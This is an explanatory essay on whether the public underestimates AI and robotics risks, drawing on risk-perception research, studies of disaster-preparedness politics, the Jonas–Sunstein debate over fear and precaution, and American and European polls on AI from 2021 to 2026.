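# Public underestimation of AI and robotics risks, and whether fear helps or harms policy

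## What it means to underestimate a risk, and why policy depends on it

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) and robots, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and disinformation, are already here or close. Others are distant or disputed. The gravest of these is existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A risk is a possible harm, measured by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Risk perception is what people believe and feel about a risk. People can perceive a risk as larger or smaller than the best available estimate.

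Some writers argue that the public underestimates the risks of AI and robots, so governments prepare too late. Their usual remedy is to frighten people. Critics answer that frightened people, and the governments they elect, make bad decisions too. Both sides assume we can tell when the public has misjudged a risk.

### Likelihood, worry and rank

A person can underestimate a risk by thinking the harm less likely or less severe than the evidence supports, by worrying about it too little, or by ranking it too low among the problems that need solving. People often run these together, though they are only loosely tied. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight possible futures with AI. A future in which people come to prefer the company of machines concerned 51 per cent of them, and only 18 per cent thought it likely. For smarter weapons the order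 was reversed: 34 per cent felt concern and 42 per cent expected it to happen. (The scale for feelings ran from "concerned" to "excited", so a respondent who felt both had no way to show it.)

An issue's salience is its rank among public problems. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers conflate how much people care about an issue with how far things on that issue are from what they want. The size of a problem is roughly the product of the two, and respondents name the issue for which that product is largest. So an issue can drop off the list because another got worse, even if people care about it as much as before. In American data from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators weakened, and mentions of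 foreign affairs rose when dislike of Russia did. A low rank for AI might mean that people think it unimportant, that they are content with how it is going, or that another problem, such as food prices, has got worse.

The wording of a survey question also affects how much concern people report. Few Americans name global warming as the country's most important problem today, but Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found more concern when they reworded the question in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. Questions that don't make people choose between issues produce very high figures. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 96 per cent of respondents agreed after a public event on AI at Harvard that AI existential risk should be a global priority. These respondents had chosen to attend, and they could have called any number of other issues priorities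 too.

Expert views on what AI may do vary widely, as Cave and colleagues note, so there is often no single correct figure for judging whether the public underestimates a risk. For likelihood, public answers can be compared with the range of informed estimates. If those estimates run from 1 to 20 per cent for some harm, nobody can show that a member of the public who answers 5 per cent is mistaken. Someone who answers one in a million is below the whole range and needs a reason that the experts have missed. A person with no view about which experts are right can't justify choosing the lowest figure because it is the most comfortable.

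There is no correct amount of worry about a risk, so the best available test is whether a person's worries are consistent. If someone thinks two harms are equally likely and equally bad, but worries a lot about one and hardly at all about the other, at least one of those reactions is out of proportion. Public attention is scarce, so issues also have to be ranked against each other. An issue ranks too low if moving some money or legislative time to it from a higher-ranked issue would avert more harm. A grave danger may therefore deserve a low rank if nobody can do anything about it.

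Ranking a risk therefore requires an estimate of its likelihood and some idea of what could be done about it and what that would require. Once these are considered, expert disagreement sometimes stops mattering.

### When a wrong estimate changes the decision

Suppose a measure costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *p* − *d*. The expected loss falls from *p* × *L* to (*p* − *d*) × *L*, so the measure saves *d* × *L* on average. This exceeds its cost when *d* is greater than *C*/*L*.

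In this invented example, a certain kind of accident would cost $100 billion, and its true probability is 4 per cent. A $1 billion inspection programme would halve that probability. To be worthwhile, it must cut the probability by more than 1 percentage point. It would cut it by 2 points, which saves $2 billion on average. A ban on the technology would also halve the probability, but it would cost $15 billion in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability by more than 15 points. The government considers each measure on its own and does what the public's estimate of the probability implies.

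| Public's estimate | Apparent value of halving it | Inspections ($1bn) | Ban ($15bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (correct) | $2bn | Adopted, net gain $1bn | Refused, rightly |
| 0.4% (ten times too low) | $0.2bn | Refused, $1bn forgone | Refused, rightly |
| 40% (ten times too high) | $20bn | Adopted, net gain $1bn | Adopted, net loss $13bn |

A tenfold error in estimating a risk does no damage in half of the cases. It changes the decision only when *C*/*L*, the cost of a measure divided by the loss from the accident, lies between the cut in probability that people expect and the cut they would get. Disagreement among experts likewise matters only when it changes the decision. If their estimates of the probability of a $100 billion accident run from 1 to 10 per cent, halving that probability is worth between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, so a measure costing $300 million is worthwhile on all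 of those estimates.

The two errors can also do different amounts of harm. If the public underestimates a risk and rejects a useful measure, it loses at most the measure's actual benefit. Overestimating the risk can lead the public to accept any measure whose burdens don't exceed its inflated benefit, so the harm depends on how burdensome the proposals are. When the only proposals are minor precautions, overestimation does almost no harm and underestimation is the greater concern, but the opposite may be true when someone proposes banning a useful technology.

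This reasoning assumes that avoiding a risk is worth no more than the expected loss. Many people would reasonably pay more to avoid a loss from which there is no recovery. For human extinction, *L* is so large and so hard to price that *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero. Almost any precaution then passes the test if one believes that it lowers the probability at all, so the debate has to be about whether it does.

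### Why people rate risks too low

The best-known explanation is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the consonants. No AI system has escaped control and caused a catastrophe, so people have no examples to recall and, on this account, will tend to judge such a catastrophe unlikely.

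*Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports that, among 2,618 Americans, experience of disaster did not predict support for spending on preparedness, whether it was measured by respondents' own reports or by records of disasters where they lived. Believing that a disaster was likely to strike their county in future did not predict support either. Information about what a protective measure costs and how well it works did shift support. Bechtel and Mannino therefore suspect that people who live through a flood learn about the hazard but not about protective measures such as dams. This gives some reason to doubt that a first AI disaster would teach the public what to do about the next.

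People also underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed subjects the first few values of exponentially growing series and asked them to continue each series. It was not unusual for two thirds of the answers to fall below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. This error hurts prevention in particular, because safeguards take time to build. A problem that doubles every year and is now at 1 per cent of the harmful level will be at only 8 per cent in three years, but will pass the harmful level before the end of the seventh year. If the safeguard takes four years to build, work has to start when the problem is at about 6 per cent and looks negligible.

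People also misjudge severity, because their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also gave the birds as a share of the whole population, and that even the largest number was only about 2 per cent, so respondents may sensibly have seen three small problems. That may explain some of the similarity between the answers. But if people respond to human deaths in anything like the same way, a disaster that kills millions will seem hardly worse than one that kills thousands, and their estimate of *L* will be too low by a factor of a thousand even if they have the probability right.

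Finally, people tend to believe that harm happens to others. Neil Weinstein reported in 1980 that American students, on average, rated their own chances of misfortunes such as a heart attack below those of their classmates, although the average student's risk cannot be below average. Later critics showed that part of the effect could come from the way researchers measure it, because most people really do have a below-average risk of a rare misfortune. Sometimes the belief is correct. Among Cave and colleagues' respondents who expected none of the eight futures to affect them in their lifetime, the most common reason was age, and those who gave it were 72 on average.

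These tendencies do not settle whether the public underestimates the risks of AI. After a vivid accident, or perhaps a good film, availability makes a risk seem larger instead. Probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is, also increases fear. Measurement is needed to tell which effect is strongest for a given risk.

### How perception reaches government

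Public opinion can shape policy because voters choose politicians who already agree with them, or because politicians in office adjust when opinion changes. Either way, an issue first has to get onto the agenda. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner compared changes in what Americans called the most important problem with changes in the share of congressional hearings on the same subjects. *Who Leads?* recounts that the two moved closely together for the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. But holding a hearing is far from passing a law, and the correlation doesn't show whether the public led Congress or both reacted to the same events.

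Politicians also have to know what voters want. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judge their voters' opinions more accurately on issues they believe voters care about. Politicians can be wrong about which issues matter to voters, so a public could be quite anxious about AI and still have little effect on policy if its representatives believed that nobody votes on it.

Researchers disagree about how closely policy follows public opinion. Martin Gilens's influential work on 1,779 policies proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 concluded that government ignores ordinary citizens when their views differ from those of affluent citizens. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this result is a statistical artefact of analysing only the policies on which the two groups differed by more than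 ten percentage points. This restriction leaves two sets of policies, those the affluent liked more than ordinary citizens did and those they liked less, with different rates of adoption. A link between support and adoption can hold within each set but disappear when the sets are combined, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Enns concludes that policy change reflects the preferences of the general public, even after allowing for organised interests, but that these data cannot show whether one income group has more influence than another.

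Another objection is that studies built on polls may miss the kinds of proposal that pollsters rarely ask about. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000. It reports that public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes, and negatively related on the issues with the most media attention. Other research has more often found that opinion and policy are more closely linked on issues that get more attention. The safest reading is that public attention gets a problem discussed but is a much weaker guide to which measure is adopted.

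### What voters reward

Another difficulty with prevention is that when it works, nothing happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how this affects politicians' incentives. They matched federal spending on natural disasters with county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

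Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, the party gained about one vote for every $27,000 spent on relief.

Yet preparedness was much the better investment. A 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, was associated with about 0.1 per cent less damage in the next cycle, or about $49 million. Each dollar saved roughly $7.37 within a single cycle and, after Healy and Malhotra allowed for interest and depreciation, about $15 in total. These are averages over projects that governments chose to fund, presumably the more urgent ones, so the next dollar would probably save less, but the return could fall a long way and still exceed the spending.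 Over the two decades to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

It is less clear why voters behaved like this. Healy and Malhotra found that they rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness is collective, and so are most of the things a government might do about AI, such as testing models before release.

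Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters want relief and have no interest in prevention, because election returns cannot reveal what people want. Of the 2,932 American adults they surveyed in 2021, 69 per cent would put prevention before relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. When asked about a hypothetical governor who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for extra disaster spending, respondents rewarded spending on prevention 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. They did not have to bear those taxes or cuts themselves, but there is some evidence from real ballots too. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 per cent of the state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had called, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums called by legislatures. Only eleven were on disaster preparedness,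 and some of those came soon after a disaster.

The two findings can both be right. The survey told respondents what the governor had spent, but in an ordinary election hardly anyone knows who paid for the levee. Gilens and colleagues suspect that the real obstacles are this lack of knowledge and legislators' mistaken belief that their constituents prefer relief. If so, governments may neglect a risk even when the public holds sensible views about it, because those views never become salient enough for politicians to gain or lose by them. A poll showing widespread concern about AI therefore does not refute the charge of underestimation, since people can worry about AI and still rank it below other issues.

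### Leaving it to the experts

One response is that if people misjudge probabilities by factors of ten, policy should follow expert assessment instead of public feeling. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, made a well-known case for something close to this in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). Breyer thought that public alarm and Congress's reactions were driving American regulators to spend fortunes on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. He proposed that a small, respected body of civil servants, insulated from politics, set priorities across the government. The worked example above lends this view some support, since only an accurate estimate led to the right choice in both decisions.

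Even when experts recognise a risk, elected governments have to approve the money for prevention, and they rarely do so unless the public asks for it. In January 2005, experts were calling the flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". As Healy and Malhotra recount, large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded much of New Orleans that August. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. New Orleans had been waiting for a federal project to improve its levees since Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The completion date had slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the project was unfinished when Katrina struck.

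Leaving decisions to experts has worked better in fields such as aviation safety, where the public long ago accepted the danger and legislatures set up agencies with budgets and powers. Public acceptance of the danger and government oversight are both weaker for AI, and AI experts disagree about the size of the risk, so policymakers cannot yet settle on a policy just by following them.

Public attention also fades. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, in answer to a slightly different question, 2 per cent called flood protection the top concern. Attention can also be excessive while it lasts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States invested heavily in protecting passenger jets, a form of prevention that every traveller could see, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that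 in this case voters may have pushed their government into doing too much.

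## Should fear guide policy? Hans Jonas and Cass Sunstein

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) made the best-known argument for using fear as a guide to technology. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he argued that people have a duty to make themselves afraid on behalf of future generations. He was thinking mainly of the slow damage that ordinary production and consumption do to the planet, and of attempts to re-engineer human beings. The book had unusual public influence for a work of philosophy. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, describes its influence on the German Greens, and Jonas recalled that members of every party had invoked his name in the Bundestag.

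### Jonas's argument

In a 1972 lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas observed that older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. An act's effects appeared soon and close by, so anyone of good will could judge it. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over generations and often cannot be undone, and we are better at causing them than at predicting them. Jonas concluded that not knowing where a technology leads is itself a reason for restraint. The people with the most to lose are also not yet born, so they have no say in the matter.

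At that time Jonas doubted that fear could help much. In the lecture, he says that fear works against near dangers but fails against distant ones, which matter most and tend to have small, innocent-looking beginnings. In the book, he still holds this view but adds a remedy. He says we must first imagine the long-run effects of what we do, with the help of scientific forecasting, and then let ourselves be moved by what we imagine. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, contrasts this fear, which is deliberate and takes practice, with the involuntary fear of violent death in Thomas Hobbes.

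Jonas chose fear over hope because people recognise an evil more quickly than a good, and disagree about it less. Often we find out what we value only when we stand to lose it. One prospect in the 1972 lecture was that schools might give children drugs to make them willing to learn. A reader who recoils from this, and asks why, may discover a belief that children should be persuaded to learn by reasons. Jonas called this way of discovering values through alarm a "heuristics of fear". The forecast need only be possible, not probable, to serve this purpose, much as an invented case can serve in a moral argument.

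Jonas next proposed that when everything is at stake, the bad forecast should outweigh the good one. He gave several reasons. A huge gamble has many more ways to fail than to succeed. Evolution makes small changes and so small mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps and leaves little time to correct mistakes. A technology also gathers momentum once under way, so people are freest to change course at the start. Above all, Jonas held that nobody may stake the existence or the "essence" of humanity to make life better, although he allowed that a statesman might stake a nation's existence to save it from destruction.

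The rule does not follow from the point about discovery. My horror at a prospect may help me discover what I care about, but I can't infer from it how likely I am to lose that thing or what I would have to give up to protect it. Jonas partly conceded this when he called fear a useful first word but not the last. Ferguson objects that Jonas gives little guidance on how to move on from fear, although it can just as well turn into despair, fatigue or denial. Jonas also did not say who should be afraid or how much, though it would be odd to expect as much fear from a child as from an energy minister.

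Jonas's politics have troubled readers more. He suggests in the book that a well-meaning, well-informed tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a liberal democracy could. Dinneen reads such passages as an application of the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas frightens readers with the prospect of tyranny so that they will restrain themselves while they still can. This reading is attractive but hard to reconcile with Jonas's memoirs, where he says outright that democracy and individualism are not the most suitable forms of government and life for the challenges ahead.

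### Dupuy and the fated catastrophe

When a warning prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to show that the warning was needed. Jonas anticipated this problem. In a passage that the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes, he calls it "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists afterwards because things turned out all right.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory around this difficulty in a 2002 book, published in English in 2023 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. Dupuy thinks that people often know a disaster is coming without believing it. They picture the future as branching paths, only some of which lead to disaster, so it always seems possible to turn off later. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he proposes the remedy named in the title, which is to treat the catastrophe as fated. He wants us to imagine ourselves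 after it, look back, and ask what we could have done.

The obvious objection is that people have no reason to fight fate, and that a catastrophe they avert was never fated. Dupuy illustrates this problem with the biblical Jonah, who fled from his mission because he expected the people of Nineveh to repent and so make his prophecy false. Dupuy responds by leaving a little uncertainty in the fated future, so that people keep narrowly escaping it. He models this on nuclear deterrence, in which, he argues, both sides behaved carefully because war always seemed to lie ahead.

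The metaphysics is hard to accept, but the exercise works without it. Some project managers hold a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. After the meeting, everyone goes back to thinking of failure as avoidable. But when the public hears for years that catastrophe is certain, the exercise never ends, and people may come to believe it.

### Risks on every side

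The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the standard reply to arguments like Jonas's, although he was criticizing a legal doctrine, the precautionary principle, and not Jonas. Under this principle, which appears in many environmental treaties and laws, regulators should guard against possible harms before the science is settled. The mild form holds only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing, and few people object to that. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because it "leads in no direction at all".

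Precautions carry risks too. Approving a new drug may expose patients to side effects, but withholding it leaves them with the disease. Banning the insecticide DDT protects birds but removes a cheap way to fight malaria. Closing nuclear plants can mean burning more coal. The principle forbids creating a risk, and every option in these cases creates one, so a regulator who applied it consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting.

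Yet people do get answers from the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, explains that this is because they see only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, so they give a drug's side effects more weight than the cures that a delay prevents. They tend to think nature is benign, so they distrust synthetic chemicals more than natural ones. They also pick up fears from the people around them, which helps explain why different societies worry about different things. On this account, people choose out of fear, and invoking the principle makes their choice look neutral.

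Some reviewers thought Sunstein had overstated his case. The Jesuit magazine America, in its review *Laws of Fear*, defended precaution by pointing to more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States from industrial toxins, and argued that regulators should not wait until they fully understand how a pollutant causes harm. Those deaths are a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but a regulator who weighs costs against benefits can also do so. The review essay *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle* finds merit in the criticism of precaution but much less in Sunstein's own proposals, which it says leave the known problems of cost-benefit analysis unsolved. Sunstein's argument shows that someone has to compare the risks on both sides, but these are seldom equal, so the comparison will often be easy.

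Jonas's rule is harder to criticize. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, distinguishes it from the precautionary principle, under which policymakers adopt provisional measures and revise them as knowledge improves. Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain and did not treat the probability of the worst case as decisive. His rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so it gives a clear answer when only one option poses such a threat.

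Jonas's rule gives no answer when using a technology and giving it up could both lead to human extinction, because it forbids both. In *Doomsday Not Coming* (2018), Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, points out that technology is also our best protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Giving up a dangerous technology could therefore leave humanity open to extinction by another route. Jonas did permit desperate gambles to avert the worst, but choosing between two of them requires judging which is more likely to end badly, and his rule was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

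### Probability neglect

Sunstein's other main charge is that frightened people stop asking how likely a harm is. The standard evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one experiment, participants made an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70 per cent chose the money, but when the chance of getting each was only 1 per cent, 65 per cent chose the kiss.

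In another experiment, they asked how much participants would pay to avoid either a $20 loss or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were as follows.

| Threat | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability of harm rose ninety-nine-fold, the amount participants would pay to avoid losing $20 rose eighteenfold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. They would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing the money when the harm was very unlikely, but less when it was almost certain.

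By the same figures, cutting the chance of a shock from 99 to 1 per cent seems to be worth only about $3, since removing a 99 per cent chance is worth $10 and removing a 1 per cent chance is worth $7. This suggests that a frightened public would see little value in inspections that made a disaster far less likely, but a great deal in a ban that promised to rule it out.

These were hypothetical questions about small harms, and the explanation is open to dispute. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that the result depends on whether the outcome is expressed as a number. Anyone can work out 1 per cent of $20, but it is not clear what 1 per cent of a shock would be. If they are right, strong feeling is less to blame than Sunstein supposed, and putting figures on a danger might correct much of the error. Either way, the finding is a problem for Jonas, who asked people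 to dwell on vivid pictures of disaster. His method may well rouse indifferent people, but it is likely to rouse them about equally whether the danger is one in ten or one in a thousand.

### Sunstein's exception

Sunstein did not want governments to ignore unlikely disasters. In his short essay *Paralyzing Principle*, he says it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. *Laws of Fear* goes further and proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Regulators may then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. They should still look for the cheapest effective measure and check that it does not create a catastrophic risk of its own.

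This position comes close to Jonas's. Suppose scientists propose an experiment with large medical benefits and a credible but unquantifiable chance of wiping out humanity. Jonas and Sunstein would both stop it. If physicists then showed that the chance was below one in a trillion, Sunstein would weigh it against the benefits and probably let the experiment go ahead, while Jonas's axiom, taken literally, would still forbid it.

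Jonas was also ready to ask industrial societies for austerity, whereas Sunstein would want to know how many people it would harm. Sunstein would have officials correct the public's fears, but Jonas wanted citizens to be more afraid. The history of flood control somewhat supports Jonas on this point, since California acted on its experts' warnings only after Hurricane Katrina.

The exception needs a threshold, because anyone can invent a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein's principle is usable only if the danger has some support in evidence or theory, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about whether its dangers have that support. Pinker argues that when experts put the probability of an unprecedented disaster at one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, they are reporting little more than their own confidence. If so, nobody can estimate the probability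 of extinction by AI, and Sunstein recommends special precautions for dangers of that kind.

Pinker avoids this conclusion by denying that the danger is credible. He argues that an intelligent machine need not want power, because the link between intelligence and dominance is an accident of human evolution. He also argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. This second claim is a prediction about how companies and governments behave under competition, so their conduct can support or refute it.

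### Does talk of doom do harm?

Pinker's larger complaint is about how warnings affect the people who hear them. Some false alarms have been disastrous. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union fed the nuclear arms race, and the fear that Saddam Hussein was building nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In both cases the remedy was dangerous and the evidence for the threat was poor. These cases are strong evidence against acting on fear of an enemy, but weaker evidence against fear that leads to safety testing, because a mistaken precaution of that kind wastes money rather than starting a war.

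Pinker also argues that people can worry about only so much, so exotic dangers draw attention away from climate change and nuclear war. But when Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, they found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change. People can apparently take on a large new worry without dropping an old one. Pinker's point does hold for money and legislative time, because what a ministry spends on one danger it cannot spend on another.

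The most serious charge against fear is that it leads to fatalism. Pinker asks why people would give up anything to save humanity if it is doomed. The main evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. A majority of respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the outlook is so bleak that people must concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

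The philosopher Émile Torres, in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, replied that fear can also be a great motivator. Torres could find no data behind a related claim that Pinker repeats, that dread of collapse is a major reason Americans are not happier. The survey's own results are a better reply. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran it, also asked whether we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future. Almost 80 per cent of all respondents agreed, while about half agreed with the statement about looking after ourselves. Many people must have agreed with both, so agreeing with the gloomier statement can't mean that they had given up. A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether frightening talk made anyone resigned, since people who already felt powerless may have been readier to believe the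 worst.

Pinker's position is narrower than the polemics suggest. In an interview with The New York Times, *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong* (2021), he said that it is not irrational to identify genuine threats, only to conclude from several simultaneous crises that we are doomed. Jonas could have agreed, because a duty to prevent disaster is of no use to someone who thinks it inevitable. The danger of fatalism is therefore a stronger objection to Dupuy, and to campaigners who present the end as certain, than to warnings that include something people can do, where it is much weaker.

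### What the argument leaves to evidence

Jonas expected frightened people to restrain themselves. Pinker expects them to lose hope or lash out, and Sunstein expects them to deal with one danger while overlooking others. There have been enough technological scares to check these claims about behaviour.

The first question about any such scare is whether fear produced a response that fitted the threat, meaning one that made the feared harm less likely and whose scale the evidence of the time could justify. The absence of a disaster does not settle this, since the precautions may have prevented it or it might not have happened anyway. The second question is what drawbacks the response had, including any new dangers it created and older ones it left unattended.

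## How the public and experts rated AI risks before September 2026

Whether the public underestimates the risks of AI depends partly on which experts it is compared with. The fullest comparison of public and expert views comes from Pew Research Center. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

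The public was much more pessimistic about AI than experts were. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported that 51 per cent of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts.

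To find out whether people misjudge a risk, pollsters have to ask about that risk. Whether people feel mostly positive or negative about AI doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, so it can't refute the claim that the public worries too little. Someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still think it has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. A panel of experts surveyed in spring 2026 seems to have held roughly this combination of views. Most of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, but the median expert put the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 at 62 per cent.

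### Worry about particular harms

Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* gives the shares of respondents who were "extremely" or "very" concerned about several AI risks.

| Harm | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

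The public is either about as worried as the experts about these immediate harms or much more worried. The biggest gap is over jobs. When Pew asked people what they expected rather than how worried they were, 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of the experts said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

This doesn't show that the public overestimates the threat to jobs. People who present papers at AI conferences know what the technology can do, but they have no special knowledge of how labour markets adjust to it. Their optimism also differed by gender, with 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. Choosing conferences with more women on the programme would have brought the experts' views closer to the public's.

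Truck driving was the one occupation for which the experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs (62 per cent against 33 per cent). Uncertainty can't explain the whole gap, because at most 26 per cent of the public were unsure about any job on Pew's list, and adding all of them to the 33 per cent would give only 59 per cent. A more likely reason is that many people doubt AI will drive well enough to replace human drivers. Only 19 per cent of the public thought that AI would drive people around better than humans do, compared with 51 per cent of the experts.

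Self-driving trucks are robots, so this is some of the best recent evidence on how the public and experts differ about robots. Other surveys tend to ask about robots and AI together. The European Commission's Eurobarometer did so in spring 2024, and more than 60 per cent of respondents across the European Union viewed the use of robots and AI at work positively.

Pew's list left out some harms that people worry about even more than jobs. In October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans online and asked how concerned they were about each of 16 possible harms. Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job losses ranked fourth. The sample was small and not random, so the exact order is not very reliable, but concern about the top three was clearly higher than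 concern about nearly all the others.

The same study gives a reason for caution about all such comparisons. People who worried a lot about one harm tended to worry a lot about the others, even harms as different as plagiarism and weaponised drones. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. When asked about a harm they had never considered, many respondents were probably reporting how they felt about AI in general. The 55 per cent of the public who said they were highly concerned about bias may therefore include people who had not thought about it.

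Respondents also worried more for others than for themselves. Fifty-five per cent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35 per cent about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4 per cent were more worried for themselves than for society. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, similarly found that people generally expected AI to raise unemployment, but that most people in North America and Europe did not expect it to replace them at work in the next few years. Both beliefs could be true, since AI could raise unemployment while most people keep their jobs. They may still weaken public demand for action, because people who expect others to bear the harm have less reason to vote on it.

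### What the wording changes

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has barely moved since. In the survey of 22–28 June 2026, it was again 52 per cent, with 37 per cent equally concerned and excited and 9 per cent more excited.

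The figure stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, oddly, even though AI became far more capable. Perhaps people had made up their minds. But the question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a respondent who went from mild unease to dread over those years would have given the same answer each time.

Max Roser, founder of Our World in Data, compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) to check how far such results depend on the way pollsters ask. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9 per cent of respondents in each survey chose the positive one. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May 2026. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 per cent said more good.

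The negative share was almost the same in both polls, at 52 per cent for Pew and 55 per cent for Quinnipiac. The questions also differ in other ways, but it looks as though most people who choose a middle answer would otherwise lean towards optimism. The finding that about half of Americans are negative about AI is therefore fairly solid, while the finding that hardly anyone is positive depends on which answers the poll offers.

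How pollsters recruit respondents can matter even more. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anybody can join. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed.

In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel and weights them to resemble the population, which corrects for traits such as age and education but not for careless answers. Another reason to doubt the figure is that it fits badly with the probabilities people give when asked for one.

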